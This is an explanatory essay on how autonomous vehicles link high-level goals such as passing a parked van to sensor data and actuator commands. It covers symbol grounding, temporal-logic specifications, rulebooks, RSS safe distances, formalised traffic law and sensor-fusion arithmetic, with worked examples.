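# How autonomous systems connect high-level goals to sensor data and actuator commands, and why it is hard

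## What the link is and why autonomy needs it

An autonomous system is a machine that pursues goals in changing surroundings with little or no human help. Common examples are self-driving cars, delivery robots and household robots. People express the machine's goals as concepts, such as a place to reach, a cup to fetch or a thing to avoid. But the machine works only with numbers, which it receives as sensor measurements and sends as actuator commands. It therefore needs a link between the concepts and the numbers, and roboticists, philosophers and systems engineers have argued for well over thirty years about how to make one.

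Suppose a car approaches a parked van that sticks out into its lane. A passenger would say "go around it". In *Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis (2018) gave a more formal version: "deviate from the reference trajectory to avoid the obstacle". The reference trajectory is the path and speed that the car follows by default, here the middle of the lane at a set speed. Such an instruction, which specifies what to do but not how to do it, is called a directive.

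Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, used the directive to illustrate the first of three barriers between human and machine autonomy. People understand goals as high-level concepts, which are hard to link to the mass of data that sensors collect or to the commands that move a machine. The directive is also far removed from the concrete goals a computer needs to work out what to do. The other two barriers are common sense, which nobody can write out in full, and self-adaptation, the human capacity to cope with unfamiliar situations and set new goals.

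### The parts of the link

A sensor turns a physical quantity into data. A camera measures light, and a lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An actuator turns a command into physical action. The car's actuators are its steering motor, brakes and drive motor. The software uses the sensor data to compute a state estimate, which is its current best description of the car and its surroundings: speed 10 m/s, position 0.1 m left of the lane centre, stationary object 38 m ahead.

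A goal is a condition on that state. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) separates invariant goals, which must hold the whole time (never touch the van), from transient goals, which the car can drop once it reaches them (be past the van). The car needs both, because it could meet the invariant goal alone by never moving. A plan is a sequence of steps or a timed path that leads from the current state estimate to the goal. Feedback means that the car acts, the sensors measure the result, and the software uses that measurement to correct the next command.

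This connection is called grounding. Grounding the word "van" means connecting it to the sensor readings that show a van is present and to the actions relevant to a van.

### The van in numbers

The values in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured. The car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in a lane 3.5 m wide. It is 1.9 m wide and has a wheelbase (the distance between front and rear axles) of 2.8 m. The van intrudes 1.0 m into the lane from the right. The car's sensors first detect the van at 40 m in clear air and at 25 m in fog. The car responds 0.3 s after a decision.

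A car in the middle of this lane has 0.8 m free on each side. The van occupies 1.0 m of the lane on the right, so a car that keeps to its reference trajectory will hit the van with the outer 0.2 m of its front. The van leaves 2.5 m of the lane open, and the car is 1.9 m wide, which leaves 0.6 m of clearance to divide between its two sides. At 10 m/s, the car reaches the van 4 s after the van comes into view, or 2.5 s in fog. The car travels 3 m before it responds, which leaves 37 m for the manoeuvre in clear air and 22 m in fog.

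One colour camera with 8 million pixels, three one-byte colour values per pixel and 30 frames a second produces 720 MB a second, or almost 2.9 GB over the 4 s approach. A self-driving car usually carries several cameras. The directive has only nine words. The output is a steering angle and an acceleration, sent perhaps fifty times a second, so the system sends about a hundred numbers a second while receiving 720 million from one camera.

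Interpreting the data is harder than handling its volume, because no single number in a frame stands for "van". Shrinking every frame to a thumbnail would cut the data a thousandfold without solving this problem. The pixel values for a white van in sunshine are very different from those for a black van at dusk, though both vans call for the same manoeuvre. A photograph of a van on a billboard gives values similar to those of a real van, but the vehicle needs to respond to it differently. The directive contains no numbers and does not specify which side to pass on, how much room to leave or when to move back, yet the steering motor needs an angle.

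### Where the link is trivial and where it is not

Many machines work without anyone worrying about how their goals connect to sensor data and actuator commands. Sifakis compares five machines, and the comparison helps show what makes the car different.

| System | What comes in | How the system arrives at an action |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature, state of the heater | Switches on at the minimum temperature and off at the maximum |
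| Automatic train shuttle | Numbers for position and speed, equipment status | A fixed controller for safety, with commands computed on the way for load and comfort |
| Chess robot | Still images of the board | Chooses a strategy from the position, with the help of stored patterns |
| Soccer robot | Moving images of players, ball and field | Computes plans during play, under hard time limits |
| Self-driving car | Data from several types of sensor about vehicles, obstacles and signals | Computes plans among road users whose number keeps changing |

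The thermostat needs almost no link because its goal, measurement and action all concern temperature. Its goal is a temperature range, its sensor reports a temperature, and its one command switches the heater. Sifakis does not count the thermostat as autonomous, since it runs a fixed controller for a fixed set of goals on stimuli that need no interpretation. The shuttle is similar, since its goals concern position and speed, which it receives as numbers.

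The chess robot has to turn camera pixels into concepts, but there are only 64 squares, each one empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, and the rules define every concept the robot will ever need. Chess is hard because of the planning. Sifakis calls the robot's environment fully observable and controllable, which is true of the game but less true of moving the pieces, since the arm can knock one over while picking up another. The soccer robot's concepts are also few and fixed by rules, but it has to extract them from moving images fast enough to keep up with the ball.

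Nobody can list in advance everything the car will meet. Vehicles and pedestrians come and go, and traffic rules, unlike the rules of chess, are hard to write down formally. Different cars can also have conflicting goals, and they have to resolve these conflicts while moving.

From the comparison Sifakis draws five functions that together make up autonomy. For the van they come to this:

- Perception interprets the raw data and extracts what is relevant: a van, stationary, ahead on the right.
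- Reflection builds and updates a model of the surroundings, in which the van takes up 1.0 m of the lane and 2.5 m stays open.
- Goal management chooses which goals apply now, and puts avoiding the van above keeping to the lane centre.
- Planning computes a path past the van.
- Self-adaptation changes the goals or their parameters when conditions change, for instance by lowering the set speed in fog.

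Sifakis also gives these functions a common store of knowledge about types of object, maps and goals. Perception has to match what it extracts to entries in that store, so that a patch of pixels is identified as a van, with a van's known properties. His slightly earlier paper, *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), listed only three factors of autonomy: choosing goals, planning operations and adapting. The later list includes perception and reflection, the sensor side of the link, as separate items.

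Sifakis accepts in 2026 that machine learning has since removed the obstacle that held autonomous systems back for decades, their inability to recognise a pedestrian in a crowded street. He still considers the next step, connecting the extracted information to stored knowledge, an open challenge because inputs are ambiguous and noisy and a machine must process a large volume of data in real time. This is one researcher's judgement, in a paper that proposes an architecture and reports no trial of it.

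### Why no design can leave the link out

Every car on the road already has a link between goals and controls, and in most cars that link is the driver. With cruise control on, the machine holds the speed while the driver watches the traffic and steers. Factories work similarly: programmable controllers run the production line while qualified staff supervise and coordinate. Sifakis defines a system's level of autonomy by which of five functions the machine performs and which a person performs. Without a person, the system still needs a connection between concepts and numbers, so the designers have to build it.

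The standard way to compute a plan starts with a graph of the car and its surroundings. Each node is a possible state, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. Some actions are controllable, such as steering left or braking. Others are uncontrollable, such as a van door swinging open. States in which the car touches the van are Bad states, and states in which it is past the van are Target states. In Sifakis's description, the planner looks for a part of the graph that meets three conditions: it contains no Bad state, no uncontrollable action leads out of it, and a suitable choice of controllable actions leads from it to a Target state. If the current state is in that part, the car has a plan that works whatever the surroundings do, as long as the graph is right. For a real street the graph is infinite, so software computes plans over a limited horizon and recomputes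 them as the car moves.

The planner needs the link to do any of this. Its search begins from the current state, which only the sensors can supply. It must also distinguish a Bad state from a harmless one, so "touching the van" has to become a condition on quantities in the state estimate. Sifakis lists this step among the limits of present methods. Finally, an arrow marked "steer left" is useless unless it corresponds to a command that the steering motor accepts, usually through faster control loops below the planner.

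If a goal isn't linked to the sensors, the car cannot check whether it has achieved it, because the software would be in the same state whether the car had passed the van or was about to hit it. Without a link to the actuators, the car also cannot act on the goal, just as a security camera that recognises every van in the street without error cannot steer around one.

Neither replaying recorded commands nor training a neural network removes the need for this link. Replaying a good driver's commands on the same street works, apart from some drift, until a parked van blocks the way. A neural network can be trained to turn images directly into steering commands, with no separate component for recognising vans. It must still steer differently when a van is there than when the lane is empty, so training has to produce the link even though no engineer wrote it down.

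### The symbol grounding problem

The best-known philosophical statement of this difficulty is Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad argues against the theory that the mind is a symbol system. In such a system, explicit rules combine arbitrary tokens based only on their shapes, and an outside reader can interpret the tokens as meaning something. For example, a planning program might have the tokens VAN and OBSTACLE and a rule that every VAN is an OBSTACLE. A reader knows what these stand for, but the program would run exactly the same if VAN were replaced by X17 throughout. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where entries lead only to other entries and never to the things they describe.

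Defenders of the theory answered that the symbols get their meaning once the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this answer left most of the problem unsolved, namely how to pick out the objects that symbols refer to. His own proposal works from the bottom up, starting with iconic representations, which are analog copies of what falls on the sensory surface. These are enough to tell two inputs apart but not to name them, because the images of different categories blend into one another. The next layer, categorical representations, keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from anything they might be confused with. A neural network could learn those features from examples paired with names. The names then serve as elementary symbols, which can be combined. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first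 sight from the description "horse with stripes". Similarly, software that can detect vans and can detect that an object is stationary has what it needs to identify a "stationary van".

Much of Harnad's account reads like a sketch of later machine perception, but it covers only the sensing half of the link. Harnad set motor skills aside in a footnote, assuming that the account of sensing would also apply to movement, so he did not separately explain how "go around" connects to movement.

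Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for modelling minds and not for AI in general, though he expected that grounding symbols might improve performance in robotics and machine vision. He wanted meaning to be intrinsic to the system, independent of any human reader. His argument builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces fluent replies without understanding a word. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle was criticizing neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad was criticizing only symbolic programs and was hopeful of a solution. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, in Searle's view, the room would not understand Chinese even with cameras and microphones attached.

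Attaching a camera lets the car connect its VAN token to actual vans. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) distinguishes the causal connection that sensors and effectors can produce between outside reality and internal symbols from the wider question of what makes a symbol be about something. The causal connection is the engineering part. An engineer can measure how reliably the VAN token appears when a van is there and stays absent when there is none, including at 40 m and in fog, without holding any view on whether the car understands what a van is.

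### Brooks and the world as its own model

In the same year, Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, attacked the symbolic tradition in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He thought a robot could do without most of its internal description of the world, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, he argued, but the robot has to sense it appropriately and often enough. His robots consisted of layers, each of which connected sensors to actuators and produced its own behaviour.

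One of them, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from people's desks, and its behaviours exchanged no internal messages. After the can-finding behaviour lined the robot up with a can, the arm's software detected that the wheels had stopped and started moving the arm. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

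A car built like Allen would steer away from the van without containing any token for vans, and a further layer could bring it back on course afterwards. A machine can therefore do a fair amount of avoiding with very few concepts, but it still needs the link. Brooks insists that a robot must in the end express all its goals as physical action and draw all its knowledge from physical sensors, and that this forces the designer to make everything explicit. The designer connects "avoid the obstacle" to sensor readings and motor commands by choosing the forces and layers. Brooks's robots mostly lacked a way to receive a new directive. The closest he describes is the panel of push buttons on Toto, a robot that built its own map and could travel to a chosen place on it. His list of problems to solve soon included how to make more than a dozen or so behaviours cooperate and how to combine several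 sources of perceptual information, both of which a car in traffic needs.

Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, found Brooks's approach promising for fully intelligent agents but not for conscious ones. Engineers don't have to settle the question of consciousness to build a car that can pass a van. The engineering question Brooks raises is how much a machine should store between sensing and acting, and for how long. The car moves a third of a metre between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, so a stored picture is soon out of date. Frequent sensing handles that well, but it doesn't help with things the sensors cannot currently see. If the car relies on a forward camera, the van leaves the camera's view while the car is still alongside it, and the software has to keep avoiding a van that no sensor detects.

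## Stating a goal so that sensor data can show whether it is met

Software cannot check whether a car is meeting a passenger's request to "keep clear of the van", because the request doesn't specify which quantity to measure, what value counts as clear or how long the condition has to hold. Someone has to specify all three before the car drives.

### From a sentence to predicates

The designer first chooses the quantities used to state the goal. Goals in traffic concern lanes and other vehicles, so a satellite position is a poor choice. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, describes each vehicle by its distance along a lane's centre line, its sideways offset from that line, and its speed, acceleration and heading.

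Even the unit of measurement matters. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car that follows the edge of a widening lane. Its offset from the lane centre grows in metres, though no driver would say it was moving sideways within its lane. The paper therefore measures the offset as a fraction of the lane width, which stays at one half throughout.

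The next step is to define predicates, which are statements about the state that are true or false. Maierhofer and colleagues define one vehicle as being in front of another if its rear bumper is further along the lane than the other's front bumper. A vehicle is at a standstill if its speed is within 0.01 m/s of zero, a tolerance that allows for measurement error. It is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) or less. The designers chose the minimum of three vehicles themselves, and a minimum of four would exclude some of the same traffic.

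The goal of passing the van can be stated with two predicates. The first is "gap ≥ 0.5 m", where the gap is the shortest distance between the bodies of the car and the van. The second is "past", which becomes true once the car's rear bumper is beyond the far end of the van.

### Signal temporal logic

A predicate describes one instant, but a goal covers a stretch of time, which temporal logics can describe. Linear temporal logic can express that one thing happens after another, but not how many seconds pass in between. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has intervals and works directly on measured signals such as the gap. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) credits STL to Maler and Nickovic in 2004.

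Two operators are enough for the van. G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment, and F ("in the future") means that it holds at some moment. The sentence "always keep a gap of at least 0.5 m, and within 10 s be past the van" becomes:

G (gap ≥ 0.5 m) ∧ F₀₋₁₀ (past)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the small numbers give the interval in seconds from now. The first half is an invariant goal and the second is a transient one.

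A single gap of 0.4 m shows that the car has broken the invariant goal, but no recording, however long, can show that it will keep the goal forever. One measurement beyond the van is enough to show that the car has met the transient goal. Without the deadline, no recording could show that the car had failed, since a car stuck behind the van might still pass it later. Monitoring software avoids having to show that the invariant goal will hold forever by checking it only over the available recording. Maierhofer and colleagues, for example, let an operator without an interval run to the end of the recording.

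A true-or-false verdict does not reveal how close the car came to failing. STL therefore also gives each formula a robustness value, the smallest margin by which it holds. The software computes it from the inside out:

- For "gap ≥ 0.5 m", the value at each moment is the gap minus 0.5 m.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval, and "at some moment" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of its two parts, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

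A positive result means that the formula holds, and a negative one means that it does not.

Suppose the car measures gaps of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55 m as it draws alongside the van. The margins are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 m, so the score for the first half of the formula is the smallest of these, +0.05 m. At 10 m/s the car is roughly 50 m beyond the van after 10 s, so the score for the second half is about +50 m. The score for the whole formula is the smaller of the two, +0.05 m.

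A sensor error of 0.1 m could reverse that result, because the true gap might have been 0.45 m. The designer could allow for the error by requiring a measured gap of 0.6 m, but the car has only 0.6 m of clearance in total, so meeting the stricter goal would put its left side on the lane line.

The robustness value also doesn't reflect how long a car stays close to the limit. A car that comes within 0.55 m for a fraction of a second scores the same as one that stays there for the whole pass. The value also depends on units, since the formula compares the 0.05 m and the 50 m directly. If one of the predicates were about speed, switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour could change which part of the formula sets the score. A designer who wants a meaningful minimum has to scale the predicates first.

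### Weights and ranks

Formulas like this one divide outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, which is little help when every available path breaks some rule. A cost function makes it possible to compare those paths by adding up weighted penalties for each one, and the system chooses the path with the lowest total. However, the weights can give the lowest total to a path that makes a bad trade-off.

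Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 100 points for each metre of missing clearance and 1 point for each second of delay. Passing the van with a gap of 0.3 m leaves the car 0.2 m short of the required clearance, for a penalty of 20 points. The penalty for waiting 30 s for a safer opportunity is 30 points, so the car passes. If the designer doubles the clearance weight, the penalty for passing rises to 40 points and the car waits, unless it expects a delay of more than 40 s. With any finite weight, a long enough expected delay will make the car pass with too little clearance.

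Ranking the rules avoids this. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone nearby, and returns a number for how badly the outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. The rule for a 45 km/h limit can return the time spent above 45 km/h, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. The rule against hitting people can return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking still lowers the score when the car can no longer avoid a collision. No outcome counts as infeasible, because the car has to do something even when all its options are terrible.

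A rulebook puts such rules in order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle in its way and four possible trajectories:

- A is blocked by the obstacle.
- B stays in the lane but passes too close.
- C crosses the lane boundary and keeps enough clearance.
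- D does the same as C by a longer route.

In this rulebook, the rule against being blocked is at the top and the rule for short paths is at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. B, C and D all beat A, and C beats D. B and C are not comparable, so the planner may choose either. C wins if the designer then ranks clearance above lane keeping, and B wins if the ranking is reversed. The designer has to make the same decision for the parked van.

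A strict ranking can also cause problems because no gain on a lower rule can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one. If the clearance rule always rewarded more distance and ranked above lane keeping, one extra centimetre from the van would justify any amount of driving in the opposite lane. The clearance rule in the example avoids this because it counts no violation once the car is beyond a set distance. Censi and colleagues suggest learning that distance from data on local driving, while keeping the safety rules ranked above the clearance rule.

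Someone also has to settle unpleasant cases in advance. In another example, a car that cannot stop must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. If the kinetic-energy rule ranked first, the choice could be different, depending on who would be hurt.

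A system can also combine ranks and weights. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis suggests that a car might rank safety first and weight comfort and efficiency by the passengers' preferences. This seems sensible, since few people would object to trading a little comfort for a little time.

### Safe distances

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, took a different approach with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They start from the observation that a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it. "Never be in an accident" is therefore a goal that no car can guarantee, and they replace it with "never cause an accident". Five common-sense rules give this content:

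1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way unless others give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. In the worst case, the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating, because its response takes time. The safe distance is then:

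d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. During its response time, the car behind accelerates at a rate of at most a, and then it brakes at a rate of at least b. The vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

For the car approaching the van, v is 10 m/s, ρ is 0.3 s and u is zero. With illustrative values of 2 m/s² for a and 4 m/s² for b, the safe distance is 17.1 m. The car first detects the van at 25 m in fog, so it has room to stop. If the van were driving ahead at 10 m/s and could brake at no more than 8 m/s², it would need 6.25 m to stop, and the safe distance would shrink to 10.9 m.

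Once the distance falls below d, the car must start braking within its response time and continue until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule on a single-lane road never hits the vehicle ahead. Each dangerous episode begins at a safe distance, and braking ends it without a collision, so the next episode also begins at a safe distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that no collisions occur in the longitudinal direction. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* (2019) expressed RSS in STL and found that software could monitor the rules efficiently even in heavy traffic.

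The proof assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than B. If it does, a collision is possible. A larger B is a safer assumption but requires longer gaps. With an infinite B, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which in the example with the moving van would bring the safe distance back to 17.1 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else.

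Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant as an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort-law obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that its rules have no legal basis because they do not come from national law. This matters to manufacturers because a car could comply with RSS and still break the traffic code.

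### One traffic rule as law and as formula

Researchers can instead start from the law, for example the distance rule in the German road traffic regulation. Under § 4(1), the distance to the vehicle ahead must "in der Regel" (as a rule) be large enough to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly, according to the copy provided by DRK Saarland, a branch of the German Red Cross.

Maierhofer and colleagues, in their work on interstate rules, turn such a sentence into logic in four steps. They collect the statute and the court decisions that interpret it, restate the rule in precise everyday language that lawyers can check, define the predicates, and combine them into a formula. For § 4(1) the result is, in slightly simplified form:

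G (same lane ∧ in front ∧ no recent cut-in ⇒ safe distance kept)

The arrow means "implies". A cut-in is recent if the other vehicle began it within the last 3 s, which gives the car time to restore its distance. The formula for the safe distance is the same as in RSS, except that it leaves out acceleration during the reaction time. For their evaluation, Maierhofer and colleagues set the reaction time to 0.3 s and the strongest braking to 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead.

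With these values, two vehicles both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) need only 11.1 m between them. According to Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a German legal commentary, a court in Cologne treated a distance as dangerous if it was shorter than a car covers in 0.8 s, which is 24 m at this speed. A car could therefore satisfy the formula at less than half the court's minimum distance. The formula has the right structure, but these values suit a machine with very fast reactions and excellent brakes.

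The formula also omits the phrase "as a rule". Haufe reports that German courts blame a driver only if the distance was too short for more than a moment, and that sudden braking or a lane change by the vehicle ahead can excuse a brief shortfall. The formula allows time after a cut-in but not after sudden braking. Adding another exception is difficult because courts disagree about whether the distance must be too short over at least 150 to 200 m of road, so whoever writes the formula has to choose a side.

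Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones. Only 62.92% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, and 36.56% obeyed all the rules tested. The formula counts short lapses that a court might excuse, so these figures don't show that most German drivers break the law. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but only because none stopped, reversed or got into a traffic jam. These rules raised no false alarms, but the recordings couldn't test whether they would catch a violation.

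### Can engineers formalise everything a driver must do?

In *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Sifakis discussed 28 competencies for self-driving cars from the California PATH project. Breaking them down into formal properties that could be checked on a driving system seemed to him an "unsurmountable" problem. Each competency would require properties about physical quantities, discrete events and the geometry of the surroundings.

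Researchers have since formalised a fair number of pieces, but *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) still found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) listed earlier work on overtaking and on two-lane roads, but only one treatment of junctions. The table compares some of the PATH competencies with the work described here.

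| Competency | What researchers have formalised | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another car | Safe distances in RSS and in the German interstate rules | Excuses for brief shortfalls |
| Respond to speed limits | Limits from signs, vehicle type and range of view | How to recognise the sign |
| Pass other vehicles | Three German overtaking rules | The rest of the overtaking law |
| Handle intersections and right of way | German rules for intersections with lights, with signs or with neither | Cyclists, buses and blocked views |
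| Yield to pedestrians at crossings | Not part of the intersection rules | Pedestrians and crossings altogether |
| Follow police directing traffic | Not part of the intersection rules | Signs given by police officers |

Car following turned out to be quite manageable, so "unsurmountable" was too strong for competencies that can be stated in terms of distances and speeds. Sifakis's judgement still looks right for the list as a whole. One of the 28 items, "Follow Local and State Driving Laws", covers an entire traffic code. Another is to respond to citizens who direct traffic after a crash, and a formula for that would need predicates for gestures and for who has the authority to make them. Other rules also matter for safety, not just the manageable ones. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite statistics that attribute 16.1% of German car accidents in 2019 to short distances and 17.6% to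 mistakes about priority.

Many items on the list also begin with "detect". In the work on interstate rules, the software evaluates every predicate before applying the temporal logic, so the formulas specify what to do about a stopped vehicle but not how to recognise one. Sifakis also had verification in mind, which means proving that a system meets a requirement in every case its model allows. Checking recorded drives against a formula is useful, but it shows only whether those drives met the requirement.

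### Letting a language model write the formula

The four steps from law to logic take a lot of expert work, which makes it tempting to have a language model translate the instruction. For the van, a model might produce this:

F₀₋₁₀ (past ∧ gap ≥ 0.5 m)

The formula requires the gap only at a single moment, when the car is already past the van, so a car that scraped along the van's side and then pulled 2 m ahead would satisfy it. The mistake is easy to miss when reading the formula, which looks plausible and contains both numbers from the sentence. It shows up when software runs the formula on recordings of a clean pass, a scrape and a car that waits behind the van. A useful test of such a translator would therefore count how often its formulas classify recordings correctly, because counting well-formed formulas would miss this error.

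If the passenger gives a vague instruction such as "keep well clear", the model has to guess a distance, and the finished formula does not show that the number was a guess. Asking for a cost function instead does not help, because the model would then have to guess the weights. A person should at least see every number that was not in the original instruction.

### Signs of a badly stated goal

Undefined words are the easiest fault to spot in a stated goal. The German traffic rule published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz forbids driving so slowly "ohne triftigen Grund" (without good reason) that one impedes traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues turn this rule into a formula in which a car impedes traffic if it travels at least 15 m/s below the speed it could be doing. The only good reasons the formula accepts are a slow vehicle ahead and a lower permitted or safe speed. A failing engine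 would presumably count as a good reason in court, but it doesn't under the formula. The word "obstacle" is just as unclear unless its definition settles whether, for example, a plastic bag counts.

A designer can also write rules that the car cannot satisfy together. If the rules require 0.5 m between the car and the van and 0.3 m between the car and the lane line, the car needs 0.8 m of clearance but has only 0.6 m. Rules about moving vehicles can conflict too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The actual RSS rules set only upper limits on acceleration, so the car can obey all of them by following the lowest.

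The hardest fault to notice is a formula that unwanted behaviour satisfies. The formula for the van is true even if the car mounts the opposite pavement, because it has no predicate for pavements. An implication is also true whenever its first part is false. For example, a car with a covered camera can drive into the van and still satisfy the rule "if the software detects a van, the car keeps a gap of at least 0.5 m", because the software detects no van.

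## Turning sensor readings into the things a goal mentions

The goal of passing the van is stated in terms of a gap and the far end of the van, but no sensor measures either directly. Besides its camera and lidar, the car may carry a radar, which measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects its radio waves. Software has to compute the gap from all these readings in several steps, and an error in any step can give the predicate the wrong truth value.

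### From pixels to a predicate

The first step is detection, in which a neural network outputs a box around each object it finds in a camera image, along with a class such as "van" and a confidence score. The designer chooses the minimum score that counts as a detection. Raising this minimum reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more objects.

The box gives only the van's direction, so the distance comes from the lidar. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a point 40 m away and 37.5 pixels right of the image centre lies 40 × 37.5 / 2,000 = 0.75 m to the right. The van's left edge should be there, because the right half of the lane is 1.75 m wide and the van intrudes 1.0 m into it. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), a set of measuring tools for AI agents that operate robots, does this kind of calculation for any pixel the agent selects.

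When two sensors measure the same quantity, the software can fuse their readings by taking an average that gives the more precise sensor more weight. Suppose the lidar puts the van at 40.0 m with a typical error of 0.2 m, and the radar puts it at 39.6 m with a typical error of 0.4 m. The usual weights are one over the square of the error, so the lidar gets four times the weight. The fused distance is 39.92 m, with a typical error of 0.18 m.

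Fusion only helps if both sensors measured the same object, and comparing their readings can reveal a mistake. A van 2 m wide spans 100 pixels at 40 m, so a "van" that spans 40 pixels at that distance would be only 0.8 m wide. *AnchorVLN* (2026), a navigation system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, rejects a detection if its size at the measured distance is wrong for the object named. It also rejects a direction in which the lidar would hit the floor or return too few points. The size check would reject a billboard photograph of a van at twice life size, but not one at life size.

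Next, the software has to work out which detections in successive frames belong to the same object. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes this step, called data association, as assigning new measurements to existing tracks. A track is the record of one object over time. Suppose two vans are parked 6 m apart, and the software matches the near van in one frame to the far van in the next, 0.1 s later. The track then shows a van moving at 60 m/s. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), which discusses robots that build a map while finding their place in it, calls data association the most fragile component in many systems, because one wrong match can corrupt the entire estimate.

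The software also estimates the object's speed from the track. If each position is off by about 0.2 m, two positions taken 0.1 s apart give a speed that is off by about 2.8 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. Taking the positions 1 s apart reduces the error to about 0.28 m/s. Radar measures speed towards or away from the car well, but for sideways motion the software depends on the track. It often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the current speed estimate, then corrects both the position and the speed when a new measurement arrives.

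So far the van's position is relative to the car, but the goal concerns the lane. To place the van on the map, the software needs the car's position and heading. A heading error of 1° shifts the van's mapped position sideways by 0.7 m at a distance of 40 m. The 2.5 m of open lane could then appear as 1.8 m, which is too narrow for the car, or as 3.2 m.

The goal also covers the next 10 s, so the software has to predict where everything will be during that time. A parked van will probably stay where it is, but it looks much like a van that has stopped for a moment and may soon move again.

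The last step compares the predicted gap with 0.5 m. Suppose the prediction is 0.55 m with a typical error of 0.1 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true gap has only a 69% chance of being large enough, but the predicate still evaluates to true. A designer who wanted 95% certainty would have to require a predicted gap of 0.66 m, which is more than the car's total clearance. The car could instead reduce the error by slowing down and measuring again at closer range.

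### How long it takes to confirm the van

Because any single detection may be a false alarm, tracking software often waits for several hits in a row before it reports an object. Suppose the detector runs at 10 Hz (ten frames a second), finds the van in 80% of frames and needs three hits in a row. With p as the chance of a hit, the expected wait is:

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ = 1.25 + 1.56 + 1.95 = 4.8 frames

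The formula comes from building up the run one hit at a time. Let E₂ be the average number of frames needed for two hits in a row. The next frame either completes the run of three, with probability p, or resets the count to zero. So the average number of frames needed for three hits in a row is E₃ = E₂ + 1 + (1 − p)E₃, which gives E₃ = (E₂ + 1)/p. The same reasoning gives E₂ = (E₁ + 1)/p, and E₁ is 1/p.

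At 10 Hz, 4.8 frames take about 0.48 s, during which the car travels 4.8 m. In fog, where the sensors first detect the van at 25 m, the software confirms it with 20.2 m left. This is more than the 17.1 m safe distance for a stationary van, so the car can still stop. If the detector found the van in only half the frames, the expected wait would be 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 frames, and the car would have 11 m left.

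The average also hides some long waits. Even with a hit rate of 80%, about 4% of approaches need more than ten frames.

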